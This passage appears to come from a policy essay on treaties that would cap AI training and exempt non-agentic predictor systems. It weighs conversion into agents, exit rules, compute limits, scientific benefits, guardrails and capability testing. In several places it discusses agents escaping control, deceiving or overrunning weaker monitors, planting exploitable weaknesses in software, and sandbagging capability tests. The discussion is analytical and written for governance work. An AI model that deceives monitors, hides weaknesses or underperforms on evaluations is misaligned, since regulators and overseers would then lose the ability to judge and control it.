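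With this hedge, each country could answer a conversion with one of its own. In the invented example, the violator has its agent in week 4, the inspectors report in week 8, and the other country has its agent in week 12. If an agent can't do anything decisive in 8 weeks, neither side gains much by going first, even though the response is slow. But both countries would then be running the agents that the agreement was meant to prevent. The threat to convert may also not be credible. In the version of Gan's model in which an immediate race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather stay paused than answer a breach, so no amount of monitoring deters one. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly.

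Hedging also advances the technology that agents need. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training for three reasons, all of which apply to work on predictors. First, methods improve steadily, so training takes less computation each year, and ordinary consumer computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps, which give inspectors little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less computation than current methods, which would make limits on chips much less useful.

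Scher adds in his talk that banning only larger training runs or only research would let capability keep rising through the other. An exemption for predictors would allow both. Chips and data centres bought for predictors would also work for training agents, and a more efficient way to learn from text would probably benefit both predictors and agents.

Some work on predictors, such as rewriting data as records of who said what, would be of little use for building an agent, and the agreement would still forbid research on training systems to carry out long tasks. If that research is what makes agents dangerous, years of work on predictors might shorten conversion time only a little. But it is not settled how much of an agent's ability comes from learning to predict. A cautious government would have to assume that much of it does, because it would learn the truth only after its rival had converted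 a predictor.

### Exempt institutions and exempt explosions

A similar problem arises when an agreement exempts an institution. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international body to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking. It could train systems above the limit that applied to everyone else. Critics object that there is no good place to put that limit. If it is so low that crossing it would certainly be safe, states will want to cross it for important projects of their own. If it is so high that nobody can be sure crossing it is safe, it is unsafe for the consortium to cross it too, because a system that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it. The critics also say the public might accept a limit without exceptions but would be much less likely to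 accept one that the privileged could ignore.

The case for exempting predictors is better in one respect, because it rests on the system's design. A consortium's agent is as dangerous as a company's, whereas a predictor without goals may be safer than an equally intelligent agent. But that advantage disappears when someone converts the predictor into an agent, and the dilemma then applies to the ceiling in Rule B. States will want to exceed a low ceiling, and a high one may permit predictors that would be dangerous in anyone's hands after conversion.

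A ceiling could work if most of the benefits arrive at a lower level of capability than the danger. Suppose, on an invented scale, that predictors become very useful to medicine at 50 and that a converted copy could first escape control somewhere between 70 and 100. A ceiling of 60 would then give states most of what they want and keep a margin of safety. If the medical benefits began only at 80, no ceiling would do both. One possible condition Scher and colleagues list for lifting their restrictions is an international project that is globally monitored and proceeds with due caution.

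Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for capping an exempted activity. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, a cap that Scher and colleagues cite as a model for numerical limits on AI. A separate treaty in 1976 set the same limit for explosions with peaceful purposes, such as moving earth for a canal. If the limit for peaceful explosions had been higher, either country could have tested a larger weapon and claimed it was peaceful. Because the limits matched, nobody had to judge the purpose of an explosion to know whether it was too big. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a single cap for agents and predictors, as in Aguirre's scheme. The comparison is imperfect, because a nuclear device releases the same energy whatever its purpose, whereas a predictor becomes an agent only after conversion. Other countries can also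 estimate the size of an underground explosion from its seismic waves, but no instrument can measure a predictor's capability from abroad.

### What a country keeps when it leaves

An agreement that works may still expire, and its members may leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose, and most of their exit rules cover members who want to leave early. Finke recommends that a limit on training computation last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it.

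Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement within roughly that time to stay ahead. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more time to prepare, but it could keep a member bound while an outsider overtook that member.

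When a country announces its exit, the others don't have to detect it. The four-month notice period is about 17 weeks, so under Rule A a country that obeyed the rules until it left could have its agent 21 weeks after giving notice. Under the ceiling in the earlier example, it would need 56 weeks. Both are longer than the 4-week response, so an announced exit is less alarming than a secret breach. But leaving lawfully doesn't obviously justify sanctions or sabotage, and the others might find it hard to agree on a response.

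MIRI proposes much harsher terms. A departing state would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large groups of chips and any other assets that could help it build superintelligence. If it then raced to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still take action against it, up to seizing or disabling its hardware. These terms work best for physical assets, because inspectors can watch a country dismantle its chips but can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a predictor's weights. A country that left after several years of Rule A could therefore keep its predictor, the most useful thing the agreement had allowed it to build.

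A fixed end date creates a similar opportunity. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing for rapid development, and that members might have to tighten the limits to prevent this, which would make the limits harder to enforce. Under Rule A, building a stronger predictor would be an effective and legal way to prepare. Exit rules also lead to disputes. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, then reversed the decision, and left in 2003. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, and North Korea developed nuclear weapons anyway.

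### Whether an exemption would bring in more members

An exemption may also persuade more countries to sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar bargain, which Scher describes as letting most countries use nuclear power in compensation for giving up nuclear weapons. An exemption for predictors could work the same way, as Bengio and colleagues hope, because a government gives up less by joining if it can keep using a predictor to search for new medicines.

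This is a serious argument against a ceiling, and Gan's model can illustrate it. Suppose the discoveries lost under a ceiling reduce each country's value of complying from 2.5 to 2.2. Breaches become more tempting, and both countries will pay less for monitoring. Inspectors then need 13.6 months instead of 6.9, more than the 8 months that the capped predictor allowed. With monitoring at Gan's price, the agreement would fail if the ceiling reduced the value of complying by more than about 0.06. If monitoring cost half as much, inspectors would need 6.8 months, and the agreement would hold despite the full loss of 0.3. A ceiling therefore gives the parties more time to respond to a breach but may also increase the time they need. On the same numbers, though, Rule A fails however generous it is, because a 4-week conversion leaves no time to respond.

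Benefits give countries more reason to comply with an agreement if violators lose them. A country that runs its own predictor can keep using it to discover medicines after it has cheated. MIRI would instead offer members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and deny non-members access to supervised chips. In Gan's example, if a country gained an extra 0.3 by complying and lost it by cheating, the time inspectors need would fall from 6.9 months to 3 months.

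Members could apply the same idea to predictors by sharing one that they could all query but not copy. They would keep many of the benefits of a powerful predictor, and none would have the weights needed to turn it quickly into an agent. The institution that ran it would face the same objections as the consortium, and it would have to protect the predictor against theft and misuse, as with any strong predictor. It would also learn from the queries what each country's scientists were working on, so the larger powers would probably want predictors of their own.

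## What a ceiling would cost in science and in safety

Countries could share a very strong predictor only if their agreement let somebody build one. Rule B forbids that, so they would lose whatever the stronger system could achieve that a capped one could not. If capped predictors would lead to 90 new treatments in a decade and uncapped predictors to 100, the ceiling would mean ten fewer treatments. The other 90 would arrive under both rules, so an estimate that compares AI with no AI doesn't help much in choosing between them.

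A temporary ceiling would do less harm than a permanent one. Under the five-year limit Finke proposes, some patients would die waiting for the ten treatments, but later patients would still get them.

### What narrow systems already deliver

The best-known scientific success of non-agentic AI is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, predicts it from the sequence of the chain. The system outputs a structure and a confidence estimate, and takes no other action. Bengio and colleagues cite it as evidence that scientific progress does not necessarily need agents.

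Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The prize shows that scientists value the system, but it is much weaker evidence of health benefits, because knowing a structure is only an early step towards a drug. Bengio and colleagues give no figure for the time or the lives the system has saved.

AlphaFold has almost no abilities outside protein science, so a ceiling on general ability need not restrict it, provided the drafter spares narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that most scientific investigations stay within one field, and they think specialised networks might be enough for these, at least for now. Where they are right, a ceiling on general predictors would do little to slow science.

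### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest gains from very strong general systems have come in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them written by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra had earlier produced ten results for a total of about $2,000, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

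Mathematicians have checked only part of this. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with a Lean proof, which would be 34 per cent of the 372, but the two counts may cover different things.

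OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs that have not been verified in Lean.

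A Lean proof also establishes only the statement written in Lean. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed the Lean statements matched the original problems. A similar gap had already appeared in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper did not contain the same proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

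Even if most of the manuscripts hold up, they do not show how much science a ceiling would prevent, because a capped system might have solved some of the same problems. The obvious test is to give a weaker model all 4,000 problems, but OpenAI has not said which ones its model failed to solve, and the solutions to the others are now public, so a weaker model might have been trained on them. A cap as low as MIRI's would very probably have prevented OpenAI from training its model.

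These results are also not direct evidence about predictors, because OpenAI described the systems as AI agents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Sutherland would treat that claim as unverified until others can replicate it. But to prove a theorem, a system only has to write text and perhaps run a checker. LawZero's generator could write the proofs, and Lean could take over much of the estimator's work. An exemption that covered only the estimator would therefore lose most of the benefit to mathematics, with or without a ceiling.

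It is uncertain how much any of this would help people outside mathematics. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that it could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. Faster algorithms are one possible route. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. Hindustan Times notes that the hypothesis matters in computational biology. The disproof reopens the question of how fast those computations can run, but it does not by itself give biologists a faster program. Algorithms that are faster in theory are often too slow to use on problems of ordinary size.

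Human readers are another limit. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. OpenAI has also claimed a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it is correct. A stronger system could write such proofs faster, but the committee would not read them faster unless the system also explained itself better.

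### Where experiments set the pace

Ideas are usually far harder to check in medicine than in mathematics, as Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. In mathematics and in the search for better programs, a computer can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the good ones. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and their results are only partly informative. Zitnik describes AI systems whose findings laboratories later confirmed, but considers the evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, still often anecdotal.

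The earlier example of the scientist searching through twenty candidates shows how this affects the time lost to a ceiling. Without a predictor, the search took ten and a half months on average. If a capped predictor can place the right candidate among the first six, and an uncapped one among the first three, with each place equally likely, the average search falls to three and a half months with the capped predictor and two months with the uncapped one. The capped predictor saves seven months, and removing the ceiling saves another month and a half. Even a perfect predictor would leave one month of testing.

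Clinical trials add to the part of the work that better prediction can't shorten. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however good the forecast was. If a drug takes ten years to develop and scientists spend one of them choosing the compound, a system that chose it instantly would shorten development by a tenth. The studies of novices in biology fit this pattern, since AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but gave them no clear advantage in the laboratory. AI would presumably help experts with different tasks, but they also have to wait for cells to grow.

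Better predictions could still help a great deal by preventing failed trials. Suppose companies can afford 100 trials in a decade and one drug in ten succeeds, which gives ten new drugs. If a capped predictor raised the success rate to one in five, the same number of trials would give twenty. If an uncapped predictor raised it to one in two, they would give fifty. The ceiling would then mean thirty fewer new drugs, even if neither predictor made any trial shorter.

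Whether the success rate could rise that far depends on what the existing data contain. A drug may fail because of a side effect that no one has measured in the relevant tissue or a similar one. The best estimate from all the records might then be a 0.2 probability of success for every drug on the list, and even a perfect reasoner could not tell which ones would succeed. More capability helps only while the records contain information that weaker systems have missed. After that, scientists need new measurements. Nobody knows how much is left to find in the existing records.

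Besides choosing well from a list, a stronger system might propose a twenty-first candidate that no scientist had considered, or find that two diseases share a cause. This is probably the best scientific argument for uncapped general systems, and also the hardest to quantify.

### A research cycle without an agent

Part of the loss people fear from limits on AI would come from giving up agents, but Bengio and colleagues argue that science can largely avoid that part. In the research cycle they propose, people can carry out the experiments, so Scientist AI only has to supply the theories, suggest what to test and learn from the results.

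The system prefers experiments with a large information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce its uncertainty. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. In experiment A, the first theory gives a 90 per cent chance of a positive result and the second gives 10 per cent. In experiment B, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. Before either experiment, the uncertainty about which theory is right is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected gain is

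1 − H(0.9) = 0.53 bits for A, and 1 − H(0.6) = 0.03 bits for B,

where H(p) is the uncertainty of a result with probability p. Experiment A should therefore teach the scientists about eighteen times as much, and it would be worth doing first even if it cost ten times as much.

Nobody can compute the information gain for every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate it and another to propose experiments where it is high. To create training cases for the first network, the system picks a possible experiment, picks a theory with probability proportional to its weight, and generates the result that the theory would predict. A guardrail would reject dangerous or unethical proposals. This procedure doesn't require reinforcement learning on real outcomes, which some other automated discovery projects rely on.

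The cycle would still run under a ceiling, but with poorer theories. If a capped system failed to think of the true explanation, it would choose experiments that separate two wrong ones. The system or the scientists would eventually notice that the results fit neither, but they might have spent several rounds of laboratory work by then. If each round takes three months, four wasted rounds would delay the work by a year. The delay is the number of extra rounds multiplied by the length of a round, so the ceiling would most affect fields where experiments are slow. This partly offsets the earlier point that slow experiments limit what a better predictor can save.

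### A stronger system as a teacher

Narrow systems may also depend on general ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest making narrow systems by distillation, which trains a smaller system to reproduce a stronger one's answers. The smaller system could inherit some of the stronger one's ability to generalise while covering only one subject, such as heart disease, so it would lack the breadth that makes a general system worrying.

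Distillation should help most where data are scarce. A network trained only on the records of 200 patients with a rare disease will learn very little about it. A strong general predictor could use information about related diseases, the chemistry of the drugs and the genetics involved to estimate probabilities for thousands of hypothetical patients. A student trained on those estimates might be far more useful than one trained on the 200 records. AlphaFold, in contrast, needed no general teacher because it could learn from a large public archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

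Some narrow systems are trained on the outputs of a general predictor, and they rarely learn much that the predictor hasn't, except from other data. A ceiling on general predictors would leave them with a weaker one to learn from, so it would lower the quality of some narrow systems even if it applied to none of them. The effect would be very small in fields with good archives of their own, and probably largest in subjects with few measurements, such as rare diseases.

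One way around this is to allow a single strong teacher, keep it under guard and release only the narrow student models trained from it. Thieves who copied a heart-disease model would not have a general predictor to turn into an agent. But somebody would still have to train and hold the teacher, and other governments would have the same reasons to distrust its owner as under Rule A. This also does little to prevent misuse in biology, where the narrow student itself may be dangerous.

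### Guardrails and illicit agents

The ceiling might also make people less safe, because it could keep Scientist AI too weak to act as a guardrail on advanced agents. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) warned that the monitors companies already use are weak and that very powerful agents will eventually overrun them. Using the strongest agents as monitors would also be dangerous, since they might deceive people. Bengio's solution is a predictor that understands the consequences of actions as well as the agent does but has no goals.

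A guardrail has to keep up with the agent it checks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 lines of software for a hospital, with a weakness that the agent could exploit a year later. Even an honest guardrail will report a low chance of harm if it can't find the weakness, and the hospital will install the software.

This requirement is hard to reconcile with LawZero's comparison of its estimator to a limited proof checker. Lean can check a proof that its programmers could never have found, because every step must follow fixed rules. There are no such rules for whether a piece of software or a letter to a minister will cause harm. The Navier–Stokes case also shows that Lean cannot check whether a formal proof is the one described in the paper. So the stricter requirement seems right for most actions in the world, although a weaker guardrail could be enough where an agent must justify each step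 in a form that a machine can check.

A ceiling need not cause a problem with lawful agents. A government that limits agents could set the ceiling for predictors at or above that limit, so that predictors used as guardrails would be at least as capable as the agents they check. The danger comes from an illicit agent more capable than the ceiling allows. Its operator would not submit its actions to a guardrail, so defenders would have to use predictors to check incoming software, look for weaknesses in their own systems and judge whether a message was part of a fraud. If the strongest legal predictor were much less capable than the illicit agent, defenders would miss some attacks and weaknesses.

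A ceiling would weaken defenders against illicit agents, but its supporters can reply that a working regime leaves fewer such agents to defend against. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten illicit agents appear in a decade without a ceiling, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster when defenders have uncapped predictors. The expected number of disasters is 0.2. Suppose also that a ceiling, by weakening the defenders, raises each agent's chance to 8 per cent. The ceiling then reduces the expected number of disasters only if fewer than 2.5 illicit agents appear, a cut of more than three quarters.

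A cut of that size is plausible if most illicit agents would be converted predictors. Under Rule B, someone who stole a legal predictor and put it in a loop would have an agent built on a system no better than the defenders' own. To outmatch them, a violator would have to train something stronger in secret, which in the earlier example took 39 weeks and a large number of chips. This reply depends on enforcement. The ceiling would be a mistake for the members if a major power stayed outside the agreement and kept training, because they would have only capped predictors to defend against its agents and would need months to catch up.

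A ceiling would also restrict another use that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI, which is helping researchers find out whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They consider a trustworthy system essential for this, because an untrusted agent might propose designs with hidden weaknesses. The question is less urgent while an agreement forbids superintelligence, but its members would need an answer before they could safely lift the limits. A ceiling might therefore lengthen the pause it was meant to protect, unless capped systems are good enough for most of the research.

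### The risk that would cancel the gain

All this can go into one rough sum. Suppose the uncapped predictor would save 1 million more lives each year than the capped one, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The gain and the risk cancel when

extra yearly risk × 8 billion = 1 million,

which gives an extra risk of 0.0125 per cent a year, or one in 8,000. If removing the ceiling adds more risk than that, it costs more lives on average than it saves.

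An uncapped predictor could easily add more than a one in 8,000 risk of catastrophe, as the theft example shows. In that example, thieves had a 2 per cent chance each year of copying the system. If a stolen uncapped predictor were only 0.625 percentage points more likely to lead to a catastrophe than a stolen capped one, theft alone would offset the million lives.

The million is disputed because it has to be the difference in lives saved between the two predictors, and slow trials or thin data could make that difference tiny. If the difference is 100,000 lives, the break-even risk falls to one in 80,000. A stronger predictor that found a new class of treatments might instead save 10 million, which would raise the break-even risk to one in 800. The break-even risk also depends on how one counts a life. If each person saved lives ten more years on average, while a catastrophe took forty years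 from everyone, the original one in 8,000 would fall to one in 32,000. People who also count the generations that would never be born would accept far less risk than that.

The risk is even harder to estimate. Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable. If removing the ceiling added that much risk in a single year, the uncapped predictor would have to save 80 million lives that year to offset it, and only about 60 million people die annually from all causes. Bengio and colleagues also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent. Those answers concern superintelligence in general, so they provide almost no information about the difference in risk between a capped and an uncapped predictor. Using 10 per cent in the calculation would mean assuming that predictors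 are as dangerous as agents.

The extra risk could even be negative. Suppose theft and conversion of uncapped predictors add 0.03 percentage points to the annual risk, and better guardrails remove 0.02. The net increase is 0.01 points, just under the break-even point, so removing the ceiling is slightly better. If the guardrails remove only 0.01, the net increase is 0.02 points and the ceiling is worth keeping. The two cases differ by one chance in 10,000 a year, and no existing test of a predictor or a guardrail is nearly precise enough to measure that difference.

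## Ways to write a ceiling, and how each can fail

Nobody can measure capability itself, so every proposed ceiling relies on a substitute that inspectors can already measure. Governments could limit the computation used to train a system or the speed at which it runs. They could also set a maximum score on tests of dangerous skills, cap only systems with broad knowledge, or issue licences whose conditions tighten as systems improve. A developer could comply with any of these rules and still build a predictor more capable than the drafters meant to allow.

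### Limiting the computation used in training

The most detailed proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes two thresholds. States would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Developers of systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments.

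OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train according to MIRI, so the ban on possession and use would have required any country that signed to stop using it. Being non-agentic would not have exempted a system, because Miotti's definition of AI expressly includes systems that influence the world by producing predictions.

Two years later Scher and colleagues used the same 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in their draft agreement for MIRI, but they would ban only training new systems above it. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers could also give those older models up to 10²³ FLOP of additional training. Many of these models have public weights, so governments can't stop people from running them but may be able to prevent large modifications.

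New training with less than 10²² FLOP would need no permission. That amount takes about a week on 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would therefore require owners of any larger cluster to keep it in a declared building, where inspectors can check how it is used.

For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only techniques on a Whitelist. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model's abilities were worrying.

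The same body could grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the United States or China could veto them. Research on specific applications would stay legal only while it did not advance general cognitive abilities. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but would let two thirds of a 15-member council grant the exceptions. A general predictor would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China under the first text, or ten council votes under the second.

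Aguirre defines Tool AI as systems that lack at least one of high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, which includes smart, general "oracles" that only answer questions. These systems would still fall under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's and more than any developer had used by March 2025. Developers would have to report their computation once it reached 10²⁵ FLOP.

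Aguirre also counts more of the computation, including everything that could have changed a system's answer, such as preparing its data and training any larger model that supplied examples. A developer who trained a small predictor on a large one's answers would have to count the computation used to train both. But versions that a person tries and discards do not count, so a developer could train a hundred predictors just below the cap and keep the most capable.

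### How quickly the limit erodes

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would once have taken

10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP.

After 1 / log₁₀ g years, the cap then allows what a cap ten times higher would have allowed at the start. Eventually a run of 10²² FLOP, which MIRI would leave unmonitored, achieves what a run at the cap achieved at the start.

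| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has the effect of 10²⁵ after | 10²² FLOP achieves what 10²⁴ did after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about 3-fold from the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, though this is indirect evidence about training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that figure with two others, including Amodei's guess of about 4-fold, and all three imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the gain could be tenfold or more,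 and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper combines estimates of training compute with scores from a public ranking of models to find the least compute anyone had used to reach each score. The average depends on weights that the author chose by judgment. The figure also measures how fast developers catch up with a level someone else has reached, and some may do so by learning from the leader's model. Under a cap, developers would have no legal model above the limit to learn from, so gains above it would probably be slower.

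A cap might slow the gains much further. Some methods beat older ones by a margin that grows with the amount of computation, so some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from using a few old ideas at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its extrapolated gains between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. Developers replaced an older kind of network with the transformer and later rebalanced the size of their networks against the amount of data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if computation had not grown.

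If only the other 12 per cent continued under a fixed cap, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 3⁰·¹², or about 1.14-fold, and the cap would take more than 17 years to loosen tenfold. That is an extreme reading, because Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the progress, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that AI systems may take over this kind of research relatively early, which would speed it up.

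The useful measure for a regulator is how much more capable systems become at a fixed amount of computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a median gain of about 0.4 units a year on its own capability scale. It estimates this separately from the fall in computation needed for a fixed result. Nobody has worked out how such units correspond to danger, so a regulator could see that a cap on computation was allowing more capable systems without knowing when they had become too dangerous to allow.

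The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the cap. Miotti proposed that states review it at least once a year. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it, so either country could undo the cut by doing nothing. A drafter could instead make the cap fall by a set factor every year unless both countries agreed to hold it.

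### The clash with Scientist AI

A limit on training compute would hurt Scientist AI more than an ordinary chatbot, because its designers expect extra compute to make it safer as well as more accurate. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of compute cuts the distance between the predictor's answers and the honest posterior by 10 per cent. Going from MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to Aguirre's of 10²⁷ takes about ten doublings, which would leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of the original distance. Under MIRI's cap, the predictor would then be nearly three times as far from the answers its designers consider safe as under Aguirre's.

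A developer under a cap on training computation could compensate by covering fewer subjects. Each subject would then get more of the computation, so a narrow predictor could come closer to the posterior than a broad one. A developer who believed the designers' theory should therefore choose the narrow predictor, but commercial customers might prefer the broad one.

MIRI's other rules could hinder LawZero more than the ceiling itself. LawZero's training method is new and meant for general systems. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI, and would treat an unfamiliar method in a permitted run as evidence of forbidden research. LawZero would have to get its method onto the Whitelist before testing it above 10²² FLOP. Its near-term guardrail, an adapted frontier model, would face the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training.

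Aguirre's way of counting creates a different problem. If the predictor's developers rewrote their training data with a language model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, that compute would use up a tenth of the predictor's allowance before the predictor's training began.

A limit on what a predictor may learn would avoid most of these problems. MIRI's draft would already give inspectors access to the training data for monitored runs, so they could check whether a developer had left out a forbidden subject.

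### Limiting the speed at which a system runs

Aguirre would also cap the compute used to run AI at 10²⁰ FLOP per second and require reports from 10¹⁸, roughly what 1,000 H100s deliver when answering queries. The purpose is to keep AI from working too fast for people to supervise. Aguirre compares the problem to that of a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times as fast as the chief executive does.

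Speed matters little when a predictor is answering a chemist's questions, because the chemist sets the pace. It matters once someone converts the predictor into an agent, because one operator could then run many agents or search many plans at once. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is far too high to prevent that conversion. If one answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, an invented figure, the cap allows 100,000 answers a second. The planning software that needed 4,369 queries would then finish in less than a twentieth of a second. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, could run the same queries in about five minutes if the predictor fitted into their memory.

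A lower cap would restrict a single agent, but it would also restrict most legitimate services with many users. It would also discourage guardrails. Aguirre counts connected networks and software as one system, so a guardrail would count toward the same cap as the agent it checked. If the guardrail were as large as the agent and examined every action, the agent would run at half speed, and an operator who wanted full speed would have a reason to remove the guardrail.

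Enforcement would depend on the chips. Aguirre describes hardware that runs only while a remote authority keeps renewing its permission in small amounts, which would also stop a stolen predictor if the thief ran it on such chips. Scher and colleagues set no cap on running models, which they consider much harder to verify than training them.

### Limiting tested capabilities

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but they limit computation only because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Aguirre expects that governments will need rules based on capability or risk if efficiency gains make computation a poor guide. A law could borrow a threshold like Anthropic's CB-2 and forbid any predictor able to substitute for scarce weapons experts. Miotti would have let individual states add dangerous capabilities or benchmark scores to their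 own rules, but did not specify any scores.

A system can be tested only after it is built, so a developer might build a forbidden predictor before anyone discovered that it was forbidden, and thieves could copy it in the meantime. Testing copies during training, as MIRI's technical body could, would reduce this risk. Training could stop when the scores neared the limit, although abilities might still jump between tests.

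Testers can also easily miss some of a predictor's capabilities. They can ask an ordinary chatbot a question and mark its answer right or wrong, but with a strict predictor they have to supply the claims and decide how to score the probabilities it gives. Suppose one of 100 compounds has a harmful property, and the predictor gives that compound a 4 per cent probability of having it and each of the others just under 1 per cent. A tester who gives credit only for probabilities above 50 per cent will record a complete failure, while one who ranks the compounds will find the harmful one at the top. An attacker working down the ranking would need one experiment to find it, instead of about fifty on average in random order.

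The test also has to cover what other people could do with the predictor. Testers should switch off the harm filter, lift the limits on questions and try the predictor inside an agent loop, because a thief would do all of these. Even then the result may not last. Scher and colleagues point out that a newly discovered way of prompting might make an old model do much better on an important test, so a predictor that passed in January could exceed the limit in June without any change to its weights. Further training on missing data could also raise its score, as it did for the protein models.

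A hidden agent might also do badly on tests on purpose. A predictor trained as LawZero intends should have no reason to, but a tester can't assume that the training worked, because that is part of what the regulator wants to find out.

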